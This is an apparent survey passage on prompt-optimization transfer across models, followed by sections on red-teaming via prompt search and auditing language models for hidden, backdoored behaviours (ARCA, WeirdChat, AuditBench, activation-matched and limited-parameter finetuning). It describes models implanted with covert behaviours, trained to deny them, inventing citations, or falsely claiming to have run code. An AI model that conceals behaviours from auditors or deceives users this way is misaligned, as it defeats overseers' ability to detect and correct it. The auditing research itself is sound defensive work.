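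The first two rows also show that a prompt's score on the model it was found on can be a poor guide to its score on another model. The two prompts found on nano scored the same there, within the margin of error, but differed by 15 points on Haiku. This result comes from three searches of each kind, and the weaker prompts' scores varied a lot. But HotpotQA shows the same pattern, with a gap of 1.2 points on nano and 8.9 on Haiku.

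Transfer looks a little worse when neither model's search uses a stronger outside proposer. In this comparison, GPT-4.1 mini and Haiku each proposed the prompts for their own search. Mini's prompts raised Haiku's scores by 5 to 23 points on the four tasks, but on every task they scored 1 to 7 points lower than Haiku's own prompts.

Oved and colleagues suggest that searching with a weak model produces more explicit prompts. The weak model fails when an instruction is ambiguous, so the proposer adds explicit rules, which a stronger model can follow easily. Consistent with this, the prompts were longer than the recipient's own in 40 of 52 comparisons, with a median ratio of 1.29, and they usually had more words such as "must" and "never" for their length.

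However, nobody tested whether adding or removing explicit rules changes the scores. The two kinds of prompt also came from different proposers, and Sonnet may write more explicit prompts than Haiku. The IFBench results suggest that the proposer is the explanation, because changing it had a far larger effect than changing the model that answered the questions.

### Chess puzzles

The cross-tier results come from tasks whose starting prompts scored poorly and from transfers to more expensive models. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, tested transfers in all directions between eight models and got more mixed results.

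The models received a chess position as text, with a list of the legal moves, and had to find the best one. A puzzle of several moves counted as solved only if the model got every move right. For each model, six search methods started from a one-sentence prompt asking for the best move and searched for a better prompt, using 559 puzzles for the search and another 559 for testing.

Lesort and colleagues took each source model's prompt with the highest test accuracy and gave it unchanged to the other models. GPT-5.6 Luna was only a recipient, because its best prompt was still the starting one. That left seven source models with seven recipients each. Of the 49 transfers, 31 raised the recipient's accuracy, 16 lowered it and two left it unchanged.

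How well a prompt worked on other models depended heavily on the model it was found on. The prompt found on Jev 1.13, a service that can only choose from a list of options, raised the accuracy of all seven other models. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, more than the 16.3% average from the search method that worked best on DeepSeek itself. The prompt found on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its source model, but it lowered the accuracy of five of the seven other models.

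Many of the changes were tiny. The smallest gain from Jev's prompt was 0.18 points, or one puzzle in 559. Lesort and colleagues ran each prompt three times and tested whether the change was larger than the variation between runs. A change that passes this test would probably recur on the same puzzles, but the test doesn't show whether it would recur on new ones.

They had also chosen the source prompts by their accuracy on the same test puzzles. This inflates each prompt's gain on the model it was found on, so comparing that gain with the gains on other models makes transfer look worse than it is. If some puzzles happen to suit a prompt on every model, the selection also inflates the gains on the other models.

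### Eleven models on one reasoning task

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) found that prompts optimized for one model gave no benefit on average when used on another. They tested this as part of a broader study of whether researchers can learn about a closed model by studying an open one. They ran GEPA separately on 11 models from the Qwen, Llama, GPT and Gemini families, then tried each model's prompt on the other ten.

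The task was ANLI, in which the model decides whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. On 400 questions from the hardest of its three parts, using a prompt found on another model lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 points. One model's prompt could help a second model even when the second model's prompt didn't help the first.

On average, the recipient gave the same answer as before to 90.4% of the questions, so the new prompt changed about 38 answers out of 400, for a net loss of about six correct answers. Chance alone would typically shift the score of a single transfer by about that much, so any one of the 110 results is weak evidence, although their average is more reliable.

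The searches may also have found little improvement to transfer, since each ran for only 20 steps, with 20 questions at a time. The starting prompt already gave the three possible labels, so it probably left little room to improve the answer format. On HotpotQA, by contrast, getting the answers into an acceptable form was a large part of the task.

Chlenski and colleagues also measured the small shifts in label probabilities that a change of prompt causes on each question. If two models responded to a prompt in the same way, their shifts would be correlated across questions. With ten GEPA prompts, the average squared correlation between two models was only 0.09, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

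Belonging to the same family didn't help much, as the figure was about 0.08 among the three larger Qwen models. The figures for commercial models are less reliable because their services return probabilities for only the most likely tokens, so Chlenski and colleagues had to fill in the rest. On a related measure for another test, filling in missing values cut the median agreement between hosted models from 0.52 to 0.13.

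Still, the Qwen models had no missing values, and the same prompts affected them in largely unrelated ways. A prompt can therefore raise the average accuracy of two models while changing each model's answers to different questions.

### Transfer of spurious prompts

*Spurious Prompts* also includes a table of transfers. In the worst failure, a prompt found for medical questions gave 0.13% accuracy on GSM8K, or about two questions in 1,319. The answer format is probably the cause, since even a poor model should solve more grade-school problems than that. The medical questions are multiple-choice, so their prompt presumably calls for a letter, whereas GSM8K requires a number. If the model followed the prompt and ended with a letter, the grading program would have marked nearly every answer wrong.

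This was also a transfer between tasks, which differs from a transfer between models. When the prompt came from another model, the loss could be small: Llama-3.2-1B scored 36.50% with another model's prompt and 38.66% with its own.

Both results fit the explanation that these prompts mainly set a format and discourage long replies. An instruction to be brief should help other models under the same length limit, but a prompt that asks for a letter is useless or harmful on a test that expects a number. If the strange stories in the prompts exploited peculiarities of one model, a larger drop in performance on other models would be more likely.

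Someone could replace the final formatting line of the medical prompt with the one for GSM8K and run the test again. If accuracy recovered, the rest of the prompt would have carried over between tasks as well.

### Why a prompt transfers or fails

The simplest explanation for successful transfer is that the prompt contains knowledge about the task. A definition of "urgent", or a description of the answers that the scoring program accepts, is equally useful to any model that can follow it. If this explanation is right, prompts should transfer between models from different companies, and in the cross-tier experiments they did. Prompts found on Qwen3-8B beat OpenAI and Anthropic models' own prompts by 3.8% on average, while prompts moved from one OpenAI model to another were ahead by 1.0%.

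These figures are evidence against the idea that prompts transfer only between models of the same family. Shared training data could still explain the transfer, because all of these companies train their models on overlapping text from the web. For example, their models probably learned "step by step" as the opening of a careful solution from the same kind of page. Separating the effect of shared data from that of task knowledge would require models trained on different text, which none of the studies had.

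A prompt may fail on another model because it corrects a mistake that only the source model makes. For example, Melcer and colleagues found a near-ban on answering "unknown" that suited Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which overused that answer. A model that already used "unknown" correctly would gain nothing from the rule and might start guessing.

The chess results may be an example of this. Jev can only choose legal moves, so a search on it can raise the score only by getting it to choose better ones, which is useful to every recipient. Flash Lite gave an illegal or unreadable move in about 5% of its answers, so a search on it could raise the score partly by preventing those.

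But the two models also did best with different search methods. Flash Lite did best with SIMBA, which wrote short prompts made up mostly of solved examples. Jev did best with GEPA, which wrote long passages of advice. Perhaps advice transfers better than examples that suited one model. With only one prompt from each source, the data can't separate the effect of the source's errors from that of the search method.

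A search may also pick a prompt that scored well on the source model only by chance. If that prompt then fails to help a second model, a researcher may wrongly conclude that it works only on the source. Testing it on new questions with the source model would show that it doesn't help there either.

Another useful control would be to run the search twice on the same model. If one run's prompt did two points worse than the other's, a two-point shortfall on a different model would be no evidence that the models need different prompts. Oved and colleagues ran three searches per setting, which gives some idea of this variation. The standard deviation between searches was often 2 to 4 points, larger than many of the shortfalls they report.

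### Adapting a prompt to a new model

When a prompt doesn't work well on another model, the user can adapt it instead of starting again. Karpo and Chernodub (2026) did this for grammar correction, where a model should fix the errors in a sentence and change nothing else, in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*. They started with one handwritten prompt that listed 25 types of error and gave eight example corrections. A language model, with some guidance from a researcher, then revised it separately for each of four models.

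The four versions turned out very different:

- For GPT-4.1 mini, the search dropped the list of error types and added two narrow rules, about comma splices and verb tense.
- For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it kept the list and the examples and added detailed rules about punctuation.
- For Gemini 3 Flash, it replaced the list with a plain description of what to correct and what to leave alone, and wrote new examples.
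- For Qwen3-8B, it changed little of the wording. The largest gain came from presenting the examples as an exchange between a user and an assistant.

Some of these differences may be accidents of the search rather than evidence that each model needs its own instructions. Karpo and Chernodub say the list stayed in the prompt because it still helps Qwen3-8B. But when they compared handwritten prompts, adding the list lowered that model's score from 46.7 to 44.5 without examples, and from 49.0 to 48.6 with them. The search started from a prompt that contained the list and made one change at a time, so the final prompt partly reflects the starting one.

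The adapted prompts could also transfer to another model in the same family. When Karpo and Chernodub used the version written for Gemini 3 Flash with the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro, it scored 78.3 on a standard test, 0.4 points below the best single model trained for the task. Part of that result comes from giving the model several sentences at once, which made it less likely to change correct text. The score alone also doesn't show the gain or the shortfall.

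PromptBridge (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid a new search for every task by learning how the prompts for two models differ. It searches for a good prompt for each model on each of a few calibration tasks, then uses the resulting pairs to learn a mapping from the source model's prompts to the recipient's. For a new task, it applies that mapping to the source's prompt to produce one for the recipient.

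For example, the recipient's prompts on the calibration tasks might always give the answer format in the last line, while the source's prompts give it first. If the bicycle shop switched from the source to the recipient, PromptBridge could move "Answer yes or no" to the end of the shop's prompt without testing any candidates on the shop's messages.

The approach depends on differences between the two models that stay the same from task to task, such as one model's tendency to ignore a format instruction at the start of the prompt. It would not correct a misunderstanding of what the shop means by "urgent", because the calibration tasks could not reveal it. With few calibration tasks, the method may also learn accidents like the list that survived in the prompt for Qwen3-8B. The initial searches also cost money, so PromptBridge makes most sense for someone with many prompts to move between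 the same two models.

Oved and colleagues argue that a prompt needs no adaptation when it moves to a stronger model, and contrast this with the sharp losses that PromptBridge reports between models of similar ability. Their own results mostly support the claim about stronger models, but they ranked models by price, which is only a rough guide to ability. In 17 of 75 comparisons between neighbouring price levels, the more expensive model scored lower. The chess results are also mixed, with some prompts from weak models helping stronger ones and others harming them.

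Anyone with labelled examples can test whether a found prompt transfers by running it and the starting prompt on the second model. With 200 questions, this takes 400 calls, about a tenth of the runs in a typical GEPA search. If exactly one of the two prompts is right on 40 of those questions, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about six correct answers, or three percentage points. A test of this size would detect a large gain like those on HotpotQA, but it would miss most of the changes in the chess study.

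## Whether search can bring out unintended or hidden behaviour

A prompt search keeps whatever its scoring rule rewards, and that rule can reward failures instead of right answers. When it does, the program proposes prompts, keeps the ones that make the target model misbehave, and writes variations on them. Deliberately attacking a system to find its faults is called red teaming, a term AI researchers took from computer security.

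### Early searches for failures

*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) describes how Perez, Huang and colleagues used one language model to red-team another in 2022. They fine-tuned a model (trained it further on new examples) to write prompts that drew toxic replies from the target. They identified the toxic replies using a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. The prompts read naturally because a language model wrote them.

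Jones and colleagues wanted to find rarer and more specific failures with less computation. Their program, ARCA, searches for a prompt x and an output o together, and looks for the pair with the highest value of

φ(x, o) + λ ln P(o | x)

The auditor chooses φ to describe the failure. For example, φ could be high when x is French and o is English, which would be an odd continuation. P(o | x) is the probability that the model writes o after x, and λ sets its weight. Without the second term, the program could pair any French words with any English ones. If P(o | x) is above one half, every token of o must be the most probable one at its position, so a model that always picks the most probable token will write exactly o.

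Like the search for evil twins, ARCA changes one token at a time and uses gradients to shortlist replacements, so it needs the model's weights. It can also change the output, while the search for evil twins changes only the prompt. Jones and colleagues list auditing a model through an ordinary commercial interface as an open problem.

ARCA was tested on two small models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. It found strings of French words that GPT-2 continued in English. It also found that GPT-2 completed the prompt "Florida governor" with the name of a man who no longer held the office. Hundreds of other prompts it found were about public figures and contained no offensive words, but led to abusive completions.

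When Jones and colleagues used neural toxicity classifiers in the score, ARCA returned text that the classifiers rated as toxic but that was not. They replaced the classifiers with a cruder rule that adds up the toxicity values of individual tokens. Similarly, the instructions that made InstructGPT reply "No comment" earned it a high score for truthfulness without making it answer the question.

Jones and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-3 on 100 of the prompts they had found for GPT-2. Each prompt had made GPT-2 write a particular two-token toxic phrase. GPT-3 began with the same token in 50% of cases and wrote the identical phrase in 4%. The researchers read the outputs themselves and judged 21% of them toxic.

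However, the 21% has no baseline. The test allowed offensive prompts, and Jones and colleagues print a random sample of prompts from the same task, most of which contain swearing or insults. GPT-3 may have continued abusive text with more abuse, as it might have done with abusive prompts that nobody had optimised. The 4% is harder to explain that way, but it amounts to only four prompts.

Similar searches can find prompts that get past a model's safety training, as Shelar and Desell report in *ToxSearch* (2025).

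### Failures in current models

Search still finds failures in much newer models. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) searched six open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B, for behaviour that a single user message can set off. They published more than 1,300 patterns, each a cluster of similar prompts that produce the same behaviour. Some of the behaviours are harmless, such as making up a name for the user, and others are dangerous, such as encouraging self-harm. In one case, for reasons the researchers don't know, DeepSeek's model answered in Russian when it was asked in English whether to sacrifice one passenger to save a sinking lifeboat.

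A white-box search gradually changed prompts towards a chosen behaviour, and a black-box search wrote and tested many prompts. Another model judged each reply by answering a list of yes-or-no questions. The searches also exploited gaps in these lists. With an early version of one list, for example, the judge counted a suggestion to put ice on the skin as harmful advice. People then checked the replies the searches had found, and a language model revised the questions until the judge agreed with the human checkers.

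Chowdhury and colleagues ran the successful prompts many more times to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. This corrects for prompts that succeeded once by luck, as a fresh test set does in a search for prompts that improve accuracy. The rates range from 1% of replies to nearly all.

### Broad tendencies and narrow triggers

Most of this concerns unintended tendencies, which appear at a low rate under many different prompts. Suppose the bicycle shop's model also writes replies to customers, and in 1% of them it promises a free repair that the shop never offered. A program that sends it 300 ordinary messages has a 95% chance of getting at least one such promise. If upset customers get the promise more often, the program can write angrier messages, measure a rise to 3%, and continue from there. Telling 1% from 3% with reasonable confidence takes about 400 replies to each kind of message,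 so the search takes many queries, but the program can measure its progress at every step.

A hidden behaviour appears only when the input contains a trigger. Suppose someone has tampered with the model so that it promises a free repair only to customers who mention both a tandem and a yellow basket. A message that mentions only one of these gets a normal reply and scores zero, the same as a message about the weather. The scores therefore don't show which candidates are closer to the trigger, and keeping the best ones is no better than starting again at random.

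Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, built a model with a joint trigger. Its replies take on a political slant only when the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a position on policy. The training data also paired ordinary replies with prompts that nearly met the trigger conditions, so the model learned to behave normally on those prompts.

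Output probabilities can sometimes guide a search when the replies themselves show no progress. If a new wording raises the chance of a free-repair promise from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a program that reads only the replies will almost certainly detect no change, while one that reads the probabilities will detect a hundredfold increase. The second term in ARCA's formula uses probabilities in this way. But the program needs a target reply, and the provider must reveal the probabilities. Even then, a carefully trained trigger might leave the probabilities unchanged for prompts that nearly match it.

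A separate obstacle is that searchers may not know what to look for. The shop would count promises of free repairs only if it already suspected them, and a search that scored urgent and non-urgent labels would miss them. A broader score can cover more kinds of misbehaviour but is less precise. Petri, a program that turns short instructions into whole test conversations, rates them by how concerning and how bizarre they are. OpenAI looked for real conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and found that they were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of its rules for model behaviour. This method can help find failures that already bother users, but not those whose trigger no user has typed yet.

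### How many guesses a trigger takes

When near misses give no information, the search is a series of guesses. If each independent proposal has a probability q of containing the trigger, and the trigger always works, the chance of finding it within n proposals is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The table gives this chance for three values of q.

| Share of proposals that contain the trigger | 300 proposals | 1,000 proposals | 30,000 proposals |
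|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 9.5% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A 95% chance takes about 3/q proposals. If the trigger works only one time in ten, the search needs ten times as many.

A proposer that guesses well raises q, and raising q a hundredfold helps as much as trying a hundred times as many prompts. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained models to guess which prompts would produce a given behaviour, much as APE guesses an instruction from examples of correct answers.

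Good guesses help only when the trigger is guessable. A proposer might soon try a customer who claims to work for the shop, or a message that says nobody will check the reply, but it is unlikely to find a random string of characters. If there is a 50% chance that the trigger is guessable, a proposer that never tries random strings has at most a 50% chance of finding it, however long it runs. Proposals from a language model also tend to be similar, so a thousand of them may contain far fewer than a thousand separate ideas.

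The same arithmetic shows how much an unsuccessful search should reassure an auditor. Suppose the auditor thinks a model is equally likely to have a trigger or not, and that if it has one, one proposal in 10,000 would hit it. After 1,000 proposals without a hit, the probability of a trigger has fallen only from 50% to 47.5%. After 30,000, it is 4.7%. In practice nobody knows the hit rate q, and if it is one in a billion, 30,000 failures provide almost no reassurance.

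### An auditing contest with known answers

To test whether an auditor can find hidden behaviour, testers need models whose hidden behaviour they already know. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 such models, built from the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 implanted behaviours and rarely discloses it when asked. For example, one gives only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic, another invents citations on AI safety, and another expresses doubts about AI regulation when a particular law comes up.

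They implanted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 sample conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 documents that described the behaviour, written as reports on fictional tests of the model.

Many of the models then confessed readily, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to. They collected confessions, had a language model rewrite them to remove the revealing parts, and trained the models on the results. For half of the models, they used a method called KTO, which also uses the original confessions as examples of what not to write. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of implanting them and two ways of training against confession gave 56 models.

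The auditor was an agent, a language model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model at length, and finished with ten guesses about the implanted behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged any of the guesses correct. The agent could always chat with the model it was auditing and set that model's system prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues tested what each extra tool added, with 16 runs for every combination of tool and model.

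| Extra tool | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Text completion makes the model continue a raw piece of text instead of answering as an assistant. User sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling makes it continue a reply whose opening words the auditor has chosen. In each case a helper model wrote a varied set of inputs and the program returned all the results. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same tools achieved only 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than chat alone. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it.

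These are black-box tools, but they require control over how the text reaches the model, which a customer who can only type into a chat window may not have.

Honesty steering adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal values to push it towards honest replies. The steered models often produced false admissions of faults, so the agent wasted time on false leads.

How Sheshadri and colleagues trained a model strongly affected how hard it was to audit. Averaged over all the tools, the agent identified 51.3% of behaviours in models that learned from documents and had the simpler training against confession. It identified 22.2% in models that learned from conversations and had KTO training against confession, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points for those models.

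The difference is clearest for text completion, which succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. The four groups are the same size, so its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% for the models trained on conversations. A model trained on 40,000 reports about its own behaviour will probably produce something similar when continuing raw text. In that case the tool recovers the training material, and the agent reads about the behaviour without having to find a prompt that triggers it. An auditor can't assume that a real model learned its unwanted behaviour from documents describing it.

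User sampling made the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers write the user's side of the conversation, and it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on conversations (both with the simpler training against confession). It rarely identified the behaviour with chat alone. The target model in effect served as a proposer, and its guesses were very good because its own training contained the trigger.

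Some of the 14 behaviours are easy to find. Flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond with the user appear in ordinary replies, and the agent reliably spotted them by chatting. Most of the others depend on a topic or situation that a thoughtful auditor might try. None depends on an arbitrary password, so the success rates are little evidence of how well search finds triggers of that kind.

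The agent was also told that there was an implanted behaviour to find, and it had ten guesses. All 56 models had an implanted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. Sheshadri and colleagues cite contests with human investigators in which three of four teams uncovered a model's hidden objective, but black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

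### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

Some methods do not search for the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues propose activation-matched finetuning, which looks for prompts that the suspect model processes unusually, even if its replies look normal. It uses activations, the numbers that each layer of a model computes from the input text.

1. The auditor takes a second model that is presumably clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
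2. The clean model thereby learns to imitate how the suspect processes ordinary text. The prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so it has no chance to learn the hidden behaviour.
3. The auditor gives both models a large set of new prompts and measures how far their activations differ on each one.
4. The auditor reads the prompts with the largest differences, which should be the trigger or something close to it.

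One version of the measure takes one minus the cosine of the angle between the two models' activations at each layer, then adds up these values. The total is zero when the activations point in the same direction at every layer. The table shows the average result for five models, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger.

| What sets off the hidden behaviour | Trigger | Near misses |
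|---|---|---|
| Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| A fixed tag that announces deployment | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| An openly racist message | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| A user in emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| A federal employee asking for a policy position | 7.0 | 3.7 |

The triggers stand out in every case, but the near-miss column matters more because an auditor who already knew the trigger wouldn't need the method. For three of the models, the near misses are well above ordinary prompts, so an auditor who had never thought of Harry Potter could notice that harmless messages about the books get unusual treatment. For the other two, the near misses are less than one standard deviation above average and would be easy to overlook.

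The set of test prompts must also contain something close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts. A language model wrote them without being given any information about the triggers, but the researchers had asked for a few groups on topics near the triggers, on the grounds that any large collection would include such topics. This assumption is plausible for a topic such as Harry Potter but less so for an obscure password.

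An auditor with access to the activations could also search for prompts using the difference between the two models' activations as the score. Where prompts that nearly elicit the behaviour produce a noticeable difference, this score could guide the search toward it, which the replies alone cannot do.

### Testing how easily a model learns a behaviour

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) finetune a model on a few hundred blatant examples of a behaviour they suspect it has, and let only a small random share of its weights change. This method needs neither the trigger nor prompts close to it. A model that already has the behaviour in some contexts should need little training to show it everywhere, and less than a model without it.

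They measure how strongly the behaviour appears after this limited training and divide by its strength after training with no limit. If a judge gives scores of 60 and 80, the ratio is 0.75. They then repeat the procedure with a control model or a control behaviour. The share of weights trained matters a great deal, because no model learns anything if it is too small and every model learns the behaviour if all the weights are trained.

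For their first test, Kane and colleagues built five small models that misbehave only when the system prompt says that nobody will review the replies. One ignores flaws in the user's reasoning, for example, and another leaves out warnings about obvious dangers. Each had a control that was trained on the same prompts but always behaved well. When 5% of the weights could change, every model with a hidden behaviour learned to show it more strongly than its control did.

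The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary model they came from, using examples that were only related to the hidden behaviour. For the model that expresses doubt about AI regulation, the examples dismissed safety checks and favoured releasing AI systems quickly. The seven models were a favourable selection, since Kane and colleagues had picked models that showed their behaviour clearly before the test.

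| | Prompt search | Activation-matched finetuning | Limited-parameter finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the suspect | Its replies | Its activations | The ability to train it |
| What the auditor needs | A way to recognise the behaviour | A clean model, and test prompts close to the trigger | Examples similar to the behaviour |
| What the auditor gets | A prompt that sets it off | A list of suspicious prompts | A sign that the behaviour is present, without the trigger |

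Kane and colleagues did not measure how often their method raises a false alarm or misses a real behaviour. They tested only a few suspected behaviours, while a full audit would cover many and need a set of examples for each.

### Whether implanted behaviours resemble natural ones

Nearly all of these success rates come from behaviours that researchers deliberately put into the models, which could be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that training on a narrow subject changes a small part of a model in a way that other researchers can detect, whereas a behaviour that emerges over long and varied training might be spread more widely. However, they also trained their models specifically not to confess. Natural behaviours may never have had such training, so they could be easier to find in that respect.

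The 51.3% and 22.2% figures in AuditBench are for the same 14 behaviours in the same base model. Since the training method alone can make that much difference, neither figure is a good estimate for a model whose training history is unknown.

Kane and colleagues also tested behaviours that nobody had implanted. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express apparent distress after several turns of conversation. Training a small share of its weights was enough to make it do so from the start of a conversation, but training the same share was not enough for two similar models from other developers.

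Their other natural case draws on the WeirdChat prompt searches, which had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at the user or recommend hard drugs. When only 5% of the trainable weights could change, the ratio was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

This agreement between two very different methods is encouraging, but it may have a simpler explanation. A false claim to have run code looks much like an ordinary helpful reply, while safety training probably strongly discourages insults and advice to take drugs. The model might learn the false claims faster because they are closer to what it normally writes, whether or not it already tended to make them. Comparing a behaviour with equally mild ones, or with the same behaviour in other models, as in the Gemma test, avoids most of this problem.

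Nobody knows how many natural behaviours the WeirdChat searches missed, so researchers can't calculate a success rate from its 1,300 patterns. They can calculate one on AuditBench, where the total number of implanted behaviours is known, but those behaviours are artificial.

### Disposition or possible output

When a search finds a prompt that makes a model misbehave, the prompt may have revealed something about the model or simply caused the misbehaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025) calls for audits that test a model's propensities as well as its capabilities. It defines a propensity as how likely a model is to pursue harmful actions if it has the means.

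A powerful search can produce outputs that don't reflect any propensity of the model. Jones and colleagues fixed the output in advance and used ARCA to search for a prompt that led to it. With the names of the 100 US senators as targets, ARCA succeeded in 72% of its attempts on GPT-2. This doesn't show that GPT-2 has a propensity to name senators, because there are so many possible prompts that, for many short outputs, some will probably work.

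Kane and colleagues tested this more directly by trying ten known attacks on their five models with hidden behaviours and on the five controls. Some attacks supplied the opening words of the reply, and others had the model play a character. The bad behaviour appeared at indistinguishable rates in both groups. An auditor who tested only the models with hidden behaviours might have concluded that the attacks had exposed those behaviours, although the same attacks produced the same bad behaviour in controls that had learned always to behave well.

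Running the same prompt on a comparable clean model helps show whether a behaviour comes from the prompt or from the suspect model. Suppose a bicycle shop's suspect model promises a free repair in 60% of its replies to some prompt. If a clean model does so in 58%, the prompt is responsible. If the clean model never does, the behaviour depends on something specific to the suspect model.

The text of the prompt also helps show whether a behaviour comes from the model. A message saying that good shops repair everything for free supplies the idea, as did the readable prompts that steered Qwen towards option A. A message about a tandem with a yellow basket doesn't mention free repairs, so the promise must come from the model. The question about the lifeboat contains no Russian either, so DeepSeek's answer looks like a real quirk, though it should be compared with other models' replies. Gibberish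 prompts are harder to judge because readers can't easily tell what they suggest to the model.

The natural measure of a broad tendency is how often it appears across many varied situations. Anthropic's tool Bloom generates different scenarios for a chosen behaviour and reports the share of conversations in which a judge's score passes a threshold. That share depends on the scenarios, so two audits are comparable only if they use similar ones.

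However, measuring how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary situations would miss a hidden one. The tampered model almost never promises free repairs, but anyone who knows about the yellow basket can get that promise every time. A disposition is a tendency to do something under certain conditions, just as glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. For a trigger, the relevant measures are how reliably it produces the behaviour and whether a clean model responds to it the same way.

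Even an output that reflects no particular disposition can matter once enough people use a model. Suppose one message in ten million resembles a prompt that search has found, and the model misbehaves in 1% of its replies to such messages. A service that handles a billion messages a day would then produce about one bad reply a day, and ordinary testing would almost never reveal the problem. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares ways to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to turn up in a sample, though so far only for single-token outputs.
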